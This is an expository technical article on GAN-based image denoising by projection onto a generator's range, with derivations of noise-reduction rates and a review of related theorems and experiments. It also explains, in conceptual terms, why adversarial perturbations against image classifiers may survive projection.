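# Generative adversarial networks as image denoisers, and why they do not reliably remove adversarial perturbations

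## Generative adversarial networks, random noise and adversarial perturbations

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one can produce new images resembling a given collection of real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. GANs are usually used to generate images, but they can also be used as denoisers. If every image in the collection was clean, the network should produce only clean images, so replacing a grainy photograph with the most similar image the network can produce should remove the grain. Some researchers have hoped that the same replacement would also remove adversarial perturbations, the small changes an attacker makes to an image so that a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) gets it wrong.

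### Images as points

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 values. Treating these values as coordinates makes the image a single point in a space of n = 784 dimensions. A colour image has three times as many values, because each pixel needs one each for red, green and blue. A 64 by 64 colour photograph has n = 12,288, and one at 224 by 224, a common size for photographs from the ImageNet collection, has n = 150,528.

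The size of a change to an image can be measured in more than one way. Its l2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Its l-infinity size is the largest change at any one pixel. One change can be larger than another in l2 but smaller in l-infinity. For example, if 0 is black and 1 is white, lightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an l2 size of 2.8 and an l-infinity size of 0.1, while flipping a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, puts the typical l2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. The largest possible l2 distance between images of that size is about 388.

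### Training a GAN

The first of the two networks, the generator G, turns a short list of k numbers into an image. That list is the latent code, written z. During training the codes come from a random number generator, with each entry drawn from a bell curve, say, or from the interval between −1 and 1. The second network, the discriminator D, takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the real collection and not from G. Training adjusts D to make these estimates more accurate and G to make them less so. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as one formula:

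$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

E is the average over real images x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. V is high when D scores real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and adjusts G, which affects only the second term, to lower it.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between the two networks, with one or several small steps for D and then one for G. Each step follows the gradient, a list of slopes that describes how V responds to a small change in each of the network's parameters. Early on, the generated images are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, so the second term of V gives G almost no gradient to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise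 log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point with a stronger gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs, at each image, the density of real images divided by the combined density of real and generated ones. If the two distributions match exactly, that fraction is ½ everywhere, and the maximum of V over D reaches its lowest value, −log 4. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Neither condition holds in real training, and they warned that if G is updated too many times while D is held fixed, it can map many different codes to the same image. This is a serious problem for a denoiser, because it can never return a kind of image that its generator has stopped producing.

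The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this training contest, not to adversarial perturbations. The shared term is a coincidence, and it causes a fair amount of confusion.

### The range of the generator and the data manifold

The range of the generator is the set of all images G(z) it can produce from any code z, and this set is very thin in the space of images. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN on celebrity faces with k = 100 and n = 12,288 to help reconstruct images from a small number of measurements. Changing the code can move a generated face in at most 100 independent directions, while the space of images has 12,288.

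Bora and colleagues expected natural images of the right kind to lie close to the generator's range, but not necessarily in it. The distance between a clean image and the nearest image the generator can produce is called the representation error, and it is the smallest error that any method confined to the range can achieve. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out, no such method can exactly recover an image that lies outside the range.

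The usual explanation for why a hundred numbers can come close to describing a face is that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved, low-dimensional set in the space of all images, called the data manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls this assumption controversial but supports it, and repeats two observations in its favour. Small adjustments of contrast or brightness turn one natural image into others like it, so natural images are connected to their neighbours. Pixels chosen at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture, so natural images must occupy a tiny part of the space.

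They then estimated the dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The estimates ran from 7 to 13 for MNIST and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 pixel values. To test the method, they generated images with a GAN and let only ten entries of the latent code vary, so that the images could have at most ten dimensions. The estimates settled near ten. This is a sensible check of the method, but it cannot establish that real photographs lie on a manifold.

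Estimates of intrinsic dimension also vary with the method used. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave estimates between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. All eight estimates are still far below 784, the number of pixels in each image.

Another doubt is whether images lie on a single manifold. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image collections look more like several separate pieces of differing dimension. *3L-D* (2026), which describes a dataset of low-light images, presents both the single-manifold and union-of-manifolds hypotheses. The difference matters for GANs because a standard generator maps a connected space of codes continuously, so its range is also connected. If the real images form separate pieces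 and the generator covers more than one of them, its range must also contain images that lie between the pieces.

### Finding a code for a noisy image

A generator takes a latent code as its input, so it can't take a noisy photograph directly. Tripathi, Lipton and Nguyen (2018) note in *Correction by Projection* that the original GAN had no ready-made way to get from an image back to a code. A GAN can therefore denoise an image only after another procedure has found a code for it.

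The usual procedure is a search. It starts from a random code z, compares G(z) with the noisy image x, and changes z in small steps along the gradient so as to reduce the squared l2 distance between them:

$$\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The generator's parameters stay fixed during the search. When the search stops, G(z) is the denoised image. Replacing an image with the nearest one in the generator's range is called projection. The search only approximates this, because the distance has many local minima as z varies and the search may stop at one that is not the lowest. Some researchers have instead trained an encoder, an extra network that maps an image to a code z in one pass. The plain search, applied to clean images, is also called GAN "inversion" (*MimicGAN*, 2019).

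Most neural denoisers instead take a noisy image as input and output a clean one, after training on pairs of the same picture with and without noise. Some also include a discriminator. Divakar and Babu (2017), in *Image Denoising via CNNs*, first trained a network to map noisy images to clean ones, then added a discriminator that had to distinguish its output from real clean images. The network is trained against a discriminator, as in a GAN, but it learns to remove noise from noisy examples, which a generator trained only on clean images does not have. Projection relies on the generator being unable to reproduce the noise, which is why the basic method of Tripathi and colleagues does not need to know how strong the noise is.

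### Random noise and chosen changes

Random noise changes pixel values by chance, without regard to the image or the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the classifier give the wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the standard definition: x′ is an adversarial example for a natural image x if the distance between them is at most a small limit ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. Under an l-infinity limit, no pixel may change by more than ε. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could paint over a 3 with a 7. The definition assumes that perturbations within the limit do not change the image's true category.

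The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the classifier's loss J(x, y), a number that is high when the classifier does badly on image x with correct label y. They compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then move every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises it:

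$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still easily read digits altered this much. The change can be far smaller on an ImageNet photograph. In one example, an ε of 0.007 was enough, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

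An adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's score much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the n pixel values. The attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so every pixel pushes the score the same way and the total change is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each pixel with equal probability has an average effect of zero. Its pushes mostly cancel, so the typical total change is only about εm√n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the attack moves the score about 28 times as far as the noise, although both changes have exactly the same l2 size and l-infinity size.

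Much the same ratio holds for real classifiers, which are not linear. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that to alter the classifier's answer, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as large, in l2 norm, as the smallest adversarial change. The proof requires the decision boundary, the surface where the answer switches, to be nearly flat. For one ImageNet classifier, the factor was about 400.

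They also considered an attacker who can search freely, but only among m randomly chosen directions out of n. The factor then drops to √(n/m), and tests on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs) agreed with this to within about 10% on average. Blocking 99% of directions therefore means the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times larger, at least when the remaining directions are random.

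### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

A white-box attacker fully knows the classifier and its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how they work and may only be able to submit images and see the classifier's outputs. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute classifier, create adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer from one classifier to another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these terms in its taxonomy of attacks and calls everything in between "gray-box".

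In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. NIST counts this as part of the white-box case. Purification defences pass an image through a generative model to remove any perturbation before the classifier receives it. A white-box attacker on such a system knows the generator and the search as well as the classifier.

Carlini and colleagues regard a test as informative only if the attacker has this much knowledge of the defence. Designs leak, and security engineers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything except a replaceable secret such as a key. Off-the-shelf attacks are a poor guide because their inventors tuned them against other defences. A defence can also scramble the gradients that an attack follows without removing any adversarial examples, a fault known as gradient masking. Random tests can miss rare failures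 that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack within a stated limit. Improving robust accuracy often lowers clean accuracy. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on examples from their own one-step attack, its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a robust accuracy of about 82%, while its clean accuracy stayed above 99%. But Carlini and colleagues point out that the one-step attack was never meant as a strong test, and that weak versions of this kind of training can defeat the attack through gradient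 masking alone.

Tripathi and colleagues (2018) claim that projecting an image onto the range of a generator removes random noise. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) claim that it also removes adversarial perturbations, because a generator trained on unperturbed images should not reproduce them. Although the operation is the same, the two claims need separate tests because a white-box attacker can use knowledge of the generator to design a perturbation, while random noise is independent of the generator.

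## Why the nearest generated image contains less noise

Suppose random noise e is added to a clean image x₀, and the search returns the image in the generator's range nearest to x = x₀ + e. Training on clean images produces a range that passes close to them and leaves grainy images outside. The search should remove most of e, mainly because this range has at most k dimensions in an n-dimensional space, where k is much smaller than n. Random noise points almost entirely away from such a thin set, so the nearest image in the range can match only the small part of the noise that lies along the range.

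Training determines which images lie in the generator's range, and it discourages grainy ones because the discriminator learns to reject them. But even a badly trained generator could not reproduce much grain, because its range has few dimensions. An untrained generator with random weights also rejects noise, though the image it returns looks nothing like the photograph.

### The flat case

The calculation is simplest if the range is flat, meaning that it is a k-dimensional subspace, the higher-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. Write P for projection onto it. If the clean image x₀ lies in the subspace, projection leaves it alone, and the only error is the projected noise:

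$$Px = P(x_0 + e) = x_0 + Pe$$

The size of Pe depends on how the noise is spread. A convenient convention comes from Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, who give every pixel value independent noise with mean zero and variance σ²/n. The energy of the noise, which is its squared l2 size, then averages σ² however many pixels the image has. Now take k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k that span the subspace. The noise has the same variance in every direction, so its component along each of these vectors has an average square of σ²/n, and by Pythagoras the k squares add up:

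$$\mathbb{E}\|Pe\|_2^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}(u_j\cdot e)^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Projection therefore keeps, on average, a fraction k/n of the noise energy. Heckel's group works with Gaussian noise, but the same average holds for any noise that has mean zero, equal variance at every pixel and no correlation between pixels.

For an MNIST-sized image with n = 784 and a subspace of k = 20 dimensions, the share of the noise energy that remains is 20/784, or about 2.6%. Length is the square root of energy, so about 16% of the length remains. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each pixel, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), its l2 size is about 2.8 before projection and about 0.45 afterwards. With Gaussian noise, the share varies from draw to draw and falls between 1.8% and 3.3% about two-thirds of the time. For a flat range with the dimensions of Bora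 and colleagues' face generator, k = 100 and n = 12,288, the formula gives 0.8% of the energy and 9% of the length.

A denoiser that uses only the subspace can't, in general, remove more noise than this. A clean image plus noise inside the subspace could be another clean image, so the denoiser can't tell that the noise is there. Removing more noise requires a smaller k, but a smaller subspace is less likely to contain the clean image x₀, and projection removes any part of x₀ outside the subspace along with the noise.

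The same reasoning applies to denoisers that don't use neural networks. Heckel and colleagues point out that earlier denoisers relied on hand-made models of images, such as the assumption that a few wavelets (short wave-like patterns) are enough to describe an image. A generator replaces the hand-made model with a learned one.

### From one flat piece to very many

Heckel and colleagues study a common type of generator, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose range consists of flat pieces but is not flat overall. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then replaces every negative number with zero. A unit is "on" if its number is positive and "off" otherwise. For all codes with the same on-off pattern, the whole network acts as a single matrix, so it maps them to one flat piece with at most k dimensions.

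The number of pieces is large but not as large as it might be. A layer of 400 units has 2⁴⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, about 10¹²⁰, and most of them never occur. Each unit switches along a flat boundary in the space of codes, and 400 such boundaries cut a 20-dimensional space into at most 400²⁰ regions, about 10⁵². The next layer can cut each of these regions again, and so on. For a generator whose d layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_d units, the number of pieces N satisfies

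$$N \le (n_1 n_2 \cdots n_d)^k$$

With k = 20 and layers of 400 and 784 units, this allows about 10¹¹⁰ pieces.

So many pieces create a difficulty that the flat case does not have. The noise may carry x closer to some other piece than to the one containing x₀, and with 10¹¹⁰ candidates, one of them might happen to line up with the noise. A short argument limits the damage. Let x̂ be the nearest image in the range and let h = x̂ − x₀ be the error. Since x₀ also belongs to the range, x̂ must be at least as close to x as x₀ is:

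$$\|h - e\|_2^2 \le \|e\|_2^2$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling gives ‖h‖² ≤ 2h·e. Dividing by the length of h gives

$$\|h\|_2 \le 2\,\frac{h}{\|h\|_2}\cdot e$$

The error is at most twice the component of the noise along the direction from x₀ to x̂. That direction lies in a subspace of at most k + 1 dimensions, with k from the piece containing x̂ and one from x₀. There are at most N such subspaces, one for each piece.

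For any one of these subspaces, the chance that it catches more than β times its usual share of the noise energy falls off roughly as e^(−βk/2) when β is large. The chance that at least one of the N subspaces does so is at most N times that. Choosing β somewhat larger than 2(log N)/k makes even this combined chance tiny, and (log N)/k is at most log(n₁n₂⋯n_d). With high probability, then,

$$\|\hat{x} - x_0\|_2^2 \;\lesssim\; \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}\,\log(n_1 n_2 \cdots n_d)$$

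where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The enormous number of pieces enters only through its logarithm. In the example, 10¹¹⁰ pieces multiply the flat-case figure by about 12.7, before constant factors.

Even that is pessimistic, because adding up the chances treats the pieces as unrelated, when two neighbouring pieces usually differ by the switching of one unit and share all but one of their dimensions. The bound is also too loose to predict anything for an image as small as an MNIST digit, since 12.7 times 2.6% is already 32%, and the constant factors push it past 100%. It does give the rate at which the remaining noise should grow with k and shrink with n.

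### An encoder followed by a generator

Heckel and colleagues prove two theorems along these lines. The simpler one, their Proposition 1, avoids the search by using an autoencoder, which is an encoder E followed by a generator G. Their encoder has a single ReLU layer, and the generator can have any number. The combination H(x) = G(E(x)) acts as a matrix U in the region around any given image. The proposition requires that no such U can more than double the energy of its input. With high probability, Gaussian noise e that passes through the autoencoder then satisfies

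$$\|H(e)\|_2^2 \le 5\,\frac{k}{n}\,\log(2n_1 n_2\cdots n_d)\,\|e\|_2^2$$

Because the result compares the energy coming out with the energy going in, the overall strength of the noise does not matter.

The proof uses the narrow middle of the network, where the input is reduced to a code of k numbers. Because of this, each matrix U responds to at most k directions of its input. The noise has only a small share of its energy in those directions, and U can at most double it. The logarithm comes from counting the possible matrices, as in the previous argument. The weights can have any values, trained or random, within the limit on amplification. The journal version, *Rate-optimal denoising with deep neural networks* (Heckel, Huang and colleagues, 2020), adds that an autoencoder without the narrow middle denoises only if something else about its weights or design makes it do so.

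The 2019 proof gives a constant of 40 in the proposition, not 5, but this does not change the rate. The proposition also requires n to be at least 32k·log(2n₁n₂⋯n_d). For k = 20 and generator layers of 400 and 784 units, this is about 8,500 pixel values. An MNIST image has only 784, so the proposition does not cover this case.

A more basic limitation is that the proposition only covers noise alone, not an image with noise added. A ReLU network is nonlinear, so H(x₀ + e) generally differs from H(x₀) + H(e), and a bound on H(e) does not immediately give a bound on the error in H(x₀ + e). Heckel and colleagues have in mind an autoencoder that has learned to return clean images almost unchanged, but the proposition does not guarantee that the matrix U that applies at the noisy image also returns x₀ almost unchanged. If it does, the output is roughly x₀ + Ue, and the same proof applies to Ue.

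### Searching for the code

Tripathi and colleagues' projection method has no encoder, so it must search for the code. The argument about the nearest image assumes that this search succeeds. Bora and colleagues had earlier bounded the error of the best-fitting code without showing that any algorithm finds it. Finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does so efficiently every time. Theorem 2 of Heckel and colleagues addresses this gap for one kind of generator and a specific algorithm. The algorithm minimises the loss f(z), which is half the squared distance between G(z) and the noisy image x.

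They plotted this loss for a small random generator with k = 2, layers of 300 and 784 units, and no noise in the image. The loss is lowest at the correct code z₀ and has a peak at z = 0. On the opposite side of that peak, near −z₀, the surface is nearly flat and a search could stall.

A formula in *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (Cocola, 2022) helps explain this spot. A ReLU layer sets negative values to zero, so its outputs point in more similar directions than its inputs did. If the weights are random, two codes that point in opposite directions are about 90 degrees apart after the first layer, 71 after the second and 60 after the third. The images G(z₀) and G(−z₀) therefore overlap, so a scaled-down version of −z₀ fits the target somewhat better than z = 0 does, though much worse than z₀.

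A plain gradient search could get stuck in a local minimum opposite z₀, so before each step the algorithm compares f(z) with f(−z) and switches to −z if that gives the lower loss. It then takes a small step down the gradient. Heckel and colleagues found that this sign flip was often unnecessary in their simulations, but some problems do have such a minimum.

The proof that this works depends on the layers being wide and the weights random. Under those conditions the gradient at every code is close to its average over all random weights. The average is zero at only three points, namely 0, z₀ and a negative multiple of z₀, and elsewhere each step lowers the loss. The search moves away from 0 because the loss has a peak there. If it drifts towards the negative multiple of z₀, the loss on the other side is lower, so the flip carries it across to the neighbourhood of z₀. From there the distance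 to z₀ shrinks by a constant factor at each step, until the noise prevents further progress. At that point

$$\|G(z) - x_0\|_2^2 \;\lesssim\; \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where ≲ now also hides a factor that is logarithmic in the layer sizes and polynomial in the number of layers d. The search reaches the flat-case rate from any starting point except z = 0, even though the loss is not convex.

### What the theorem assumes

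The theorem assumes that the generator's weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, which is not true of a trained generator. Heckel and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the weights of trained networks often have roughly Gaussian statistics, that mathematicians have good tools for random matrices, and that no other distribution is clearly more realistic. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because a histogram of trained weights can look Gaussian even when the weights depend on one another in complicated ways, and those dependencies are what make the network produce faces or digits. However, the proof would also work for non-random weights if each layer distorted lengths and angles in nearly the way a Gaussian layer would, and a trained network could in principle meet that condition.

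The clean image must also lie in the range. If it lies slightly outside, the theorem still holds with an extra error proportional to its distance from the range. The noise must not be too strong relative to the size of z₀, and the units must have no biases, the constants that most networks add before applying the ReLU.

The least realistic requirement is that each layer be much wider than the one before it:

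$$n_i \ge c\,\epsilon^{-2}\log(1/\epsilon)\,n_{i-1}\log n_{i-1}, \qquad \epsilon = K/d^{90}$$

The theorem leaves the constants c and K unspecified. With only two layers, ε⁻² contains a factor of 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴. The bound on the number of search steps grows as d⁸⁶. Heckel and colleagues call their constants highly conservative and say they did not try to improve them, to keep the proof simple.

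Their simulations support this. They built random generators with 500 units in the middle layer and 1,500 in the output layer, only three times as many. When k was small enough, the algorithm recovered noiseless images perfectly, and when there was noise, the error was proportional to σ²k/n. They saw the same pattern with a generator trained on handwritten digits, although the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the search can succeed, and it gives no usable test of whether the search will succeed for a particular generator.

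### What later work relaxed

Many practical generators violate the expansion requirement because some of their layers are narrower than the one before. Cocola describes two earlier attempts to loosen the requirement. In 2020, Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis removed the logarithm, so each layer only has to be wider than the previous one by a factor that depends on the depth. Joshi and colleagues then used a different algorithm that allows layers to shrink, as long as layer i has at least about 5ⁱk units. For a ten-layer generator with k = 20, the last layer would need nearly 200 million units.

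Cocola replaced this exponential growth with a width proportional to k, up to logarithms and a power of the depth. Earlier proofs required each layer to behave like an average Gaussian layer for every possible input. But a layer receives only what the preceding layers can produce, and those inputs lie in a limited number of subspaces of about k dimensions. Each layer therefore has to be wide relative to k, but not relative to the layer before it. The result covers denoising with the same sign-flip algorithm. It still assumes Gaussian weights and no biases, and the power of the depth is far too high for real networks to meet the width condition.

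Other researchers have dispensed with random weights by setting the problem of the search aside. Plan, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising guarantees for optimized sampling schemes in compressed sensing*, work on the problem that Bora and colleagues studied, which is to reconstruct an image from m measurements when m is much smaller than n. Each measurement is a weighted sum of pixel values plus random noise. Their guarantee holds for any ReLU generator without biases, whatever its weights. It bounds the error by the sum of three terms: one for the noise, one for the distance between the clean image and the range, and one for how far the search falls short of the best possible fit. The noise term is proportional to

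$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\sqrt{k} + \sqrt{\log N}\right)$$

with a further factor that depends on how the measurements relate to the images. More measurements therefore average the noise away.

Ordinary denoising is the special case in which the measurements are the n pixel values. Setting m = n and squaring gives an error energy of about σ²(k + log N)/n, the same rate that the argument about the nearest image produced. The rates match because the proof by Plan and colleagues starts from the same comparison between the best fit and the clean image. The k/n rate, with its logarithmic factor, therefore applies to trained generators if the search comes close enough to the nearest image.

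Plan and colleagues also tested the prediction with a GAN they trained on celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels (n = 196,608). They changed the generator's last layer to a piecewise-linear one, used the generator's own images as targets, and repeated the reconstruction 256 times for each combination of noise level and number of measurements, m. If the error falls as 1/√m, a plot of log error against log m has a slope of −0.5. The measured slopes at four noise levels were −0.56, −0.50, −0.37 and −0.29. The first two are close to the prediction, but at the other two noise levels the error fell more slowly than predicted.

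The search remains the weak point for trained generators. Shah, Hyder and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provably Convergent Algorithms for Solving Inverse Problems Using Generative Models* that a reconstruction algorithm converges quickly, but they assume it has a routine for finding a nearly nearest image in the range. In practice they use gradient descent for this and report that it works very well. Restarting the search is another common precaution. The experiments in *Partially deterministic sampling for compressed sensing with denoising guarantees* (2026) ran it from five random starting codes and kept the result with the lowest loss. None of these results guarantees that the search will succeed for an ordinary trained generator.

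The newest of these papers, *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (Scott, Plan and Yılmaz, 2026), shows that layers before the narrowest one add no pieces to the range. Its count of the pieces also allows for biases. The denoising bound of Plan and colleagues requires only such a count, so the bound also holds for generators with biases.

Scott and colleagues also consider generators that end in a sigmoid, a smooth function that keeps every output between 0 and 1. The range of such a generator has no flat pieces to count, so they approximate the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear function, closely enough that the difference between any two relevant images changes by only a small fraction of its own size. This lets them prove that a perfect fit to enough noiseless measurements recovers the image exactly, provided that none of its pixel values is too close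 to 0 or 1. Their theorem does not show that noise is reduced.

### Where randomness enters

The bounds that shrink with k/n all depend on the noise being random. The calculation for the flat case assumes that the noise has equal variance in all n directions, so any k of them contain only k/n of the total variance. The argument for many pieces also assumes that the noise is independent of the generator. It multiplies the chance of an unlucky alignment by the number of pieces, which is invalid if someone chooses the noise after inspecting the pieces.

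Projection does not always remove noise that is random and independent of the generator. For example, noise might brighten the whole picture by a random amount. All of its energy then lies in one direction, and a slightly brighter photograph is still a natural photograph, so a good generator can probably produce it. If so, projection would leave the brightening in place. Projection works better on pixel-by-pixel grain because grain spreads its energy evenly across all directions.

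Plan and colleagues show how much the kind of noise matters by applying an existing theorem for arbitrary noise to Gaussian noise. The resulting bound does not improve with more measurements, even though the noise is random, because the theorem's proof had to cover the worst case. The 2026 theorem by Scott and colleagues also allows any noise, and it bounds the error by four times the length of the noise.

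The inequality for the nearest image, ‖h‖ ≤ 2(h/‖h‖)·e, holds for every e, random or not. If e is random noise, its component along h is almost certain to be small, no matter which piece of the range contains the nearest image. An attacker who knows the generator can look for an e with a large component along the range, and the inequality then allows an error of up to twice the length of e.

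## How well projection denoises real images

Projecting a noisy photograph onto the range of a generator removes most of the noise, but also any detail the generator can't produce. The k/n rate applies only to the noise. The lost detail, called the representation error, stays the same size however weak the noise is. Projection therefore works best on heavily corrupted images of a narrow kind, such as aligned faces or digits, and it can make a lightly corrupted photograph worse.

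### Running the search

Tripathi and colleagues took their search from an earlier paper by two of them. Lipton and Tripathi (2017), in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether gradient descent could recover the code behind a generated image. Their generator was a DCGAN, an early kind of GAN whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. Its code had 100 entries, each between −1 and 1. With the restarts that other researchers have added, the procedure is:

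1. Draw a random code z.
2. Take one small gradient step that brings G(z) closer to the noisy image.
3. Clip z, which means moving any entry that has left the interval from −1 to 1 back inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distance stops falling or the step limit runs out.
5. Start again from several other random codes and keep the result closest to the noisy image.

Clipping matters because training used only codes inside the interval, so a code outside it may not produce a clean face. Ordinary clipping sets each stray entry to the nearer limit, −1 or 1. Lipton and Tripathi noticed that failed searches often ended with entries stuck at these limits, although the true code almost never has entries there. They instead replaced each stray entry with a random value from the interval, which they called stochastic clipping. In 1,000 trials of 100,000 steps each, the search met their strictest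 success test 98% of the time without clipping, 98.4% with ordinary clipping and 100% with stochastic clipping.

The method suits codes drawn uniformly from an interval, and *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes its recovery in that case as near-perfect. Many GANs instead draw their codes from a normal distribution, which has no limits at which to clip them.

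A real photograph has no true code to recover. Lipton and Tripathi ran the search 1,000 times on an image that the generator had not produced, and the resulting codes were more than a thousand times closer together than random codes, so local minima were apparently not a serious problem for this generator. But a search can return the same image every time even if that image is not close to the photograph.

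Stopping the search early is often sensible. *Towards Recovery of Conditional Vectors from Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) found that two images can look identical long before their codes match, so the last steps may add little to denoising. They can also do harm if the code is very long, because gradient descent tends to fit the large features of an image first and the grain later. A long search can reproduce the noise when the code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, whereas a code of 100 numbers can't reproduce much grain however long the search runs.

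It's hard to know when to stop the search, because the clean image is unknown and the distance to the noisy image keeps falling. Xia, Tanomkiattikun and colleagues (2026) note in *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* that the right stopping rule for one such search depends on the task and the noise level.

### The test on faces

Tripathi and colleagues trained a DCGAN on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and compared projection with BM3D. BM3D is a widely used denoiser that needs no training. It finds similar patches within the noisy image and filters them together. The comparison used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is measured in decibels (dB):

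$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

L is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255 or 1, and MSE is the average squared pixel error. A 10 dB gain in PSNR means a tenth of the squared error, and a 3 dB gain means about half.

| Noise level | BM3D | Projection | Projection with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 29.10 dB | 33.4 dB | 33.60 dB |
| 184 | 18.55 dB | 22.0 dB | 22.21 dB |

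Projection led by about 4.3 dB at the lower noise level and 3.5 dB at the higher one, but these figures are probably for generated images. Tripathi and colleagues don't say which kind they used for this comparison, but the 33.4 dB score matches the one they report for generated images at noise level 127. A generated image lies exactly in the generator's range, so the test leaves out representation error, the main difficulty with real photographs.

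For real photographs, they report 18.43 dB without the bias correction and 19.02 dB with it, but give no BM3D score for comparison. They also say projection beats BM3D on real faces the generator never saw in training, but support this only with example pictures. They found that the methods produced similar quality at low noise.

The noise levels are ambiguous because Tripathi and colleagues call 127 a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If it is a standard deviation, it is half the brightness range of 0 to 255, and 29.10 dB would be an astonishing score for BM3D. *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's winning entry scored only 29.90 dB at a standard deviation of 50, although on larger and more varied photographs. If the two levels are variances, they are mild, and an image with noise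 of variance 184 scores about 25.5 dB before any denoising, so BM3D would have made it 7 dB worse. Neither reading is plausible for the whole table, so the table is at most evidence that projection did better than BM3D in this test, and a poor guide to how much noise either method removes.

Tripathi and colleagues also noticed that the denoised faces were smoother than the images in the training set. To investigate, they generated 400 images from known codes, added noise, ran the search and averaged the differences between the true and recovered codes. They found a consistent bias at each noise level, whereas purely random errors would have averaged close to zero. Adding the average difference back to a recovered code made the image sharper.

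The correction raised the score from 17.1 to 18.01 dB on generated images. Although it was calculated from generated images, it also raised the score on real photographs, from 18.43 to 19.02 dB. In the comparison with BM3D, it added only about 0.2 dB. Unlike plain projection, it requires an estimate of the noise strength.

### When projection helps

The similar results at low noise are what one would expect from representation error. The flat case shows why, if the clean image x₀ is now allowed to lie outside the subspace. Let r be the representation error, which here is the length of x₀ − Px₀. The error after projection is

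$$P(x_0+e) - x_0 = Pe - (x_0 - Px_0)$$

The term Pe lies inside the subspace and x₀ − Px₀ is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add. On average, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|P(x_0+e)-x_0\|_2^2 = r^2 + \sigma^2\frac{k}{n}$$

Leaving the noisy image alone gives an average squared error of σ². Projection therefore helps only if

$$r^2 < \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

If the noise has standard deviation s at each pixel, then σ² = ns², and the condition becomes r < s√(n − k). For an MNIST-sized image with n = 784 and k = 20, the representation error r must be below about 2.76 when s = 0.1, and below about 0.55 when s = 0.02. A single pixel that is black instead of white gives an error of 1, which exceeds the second limit.

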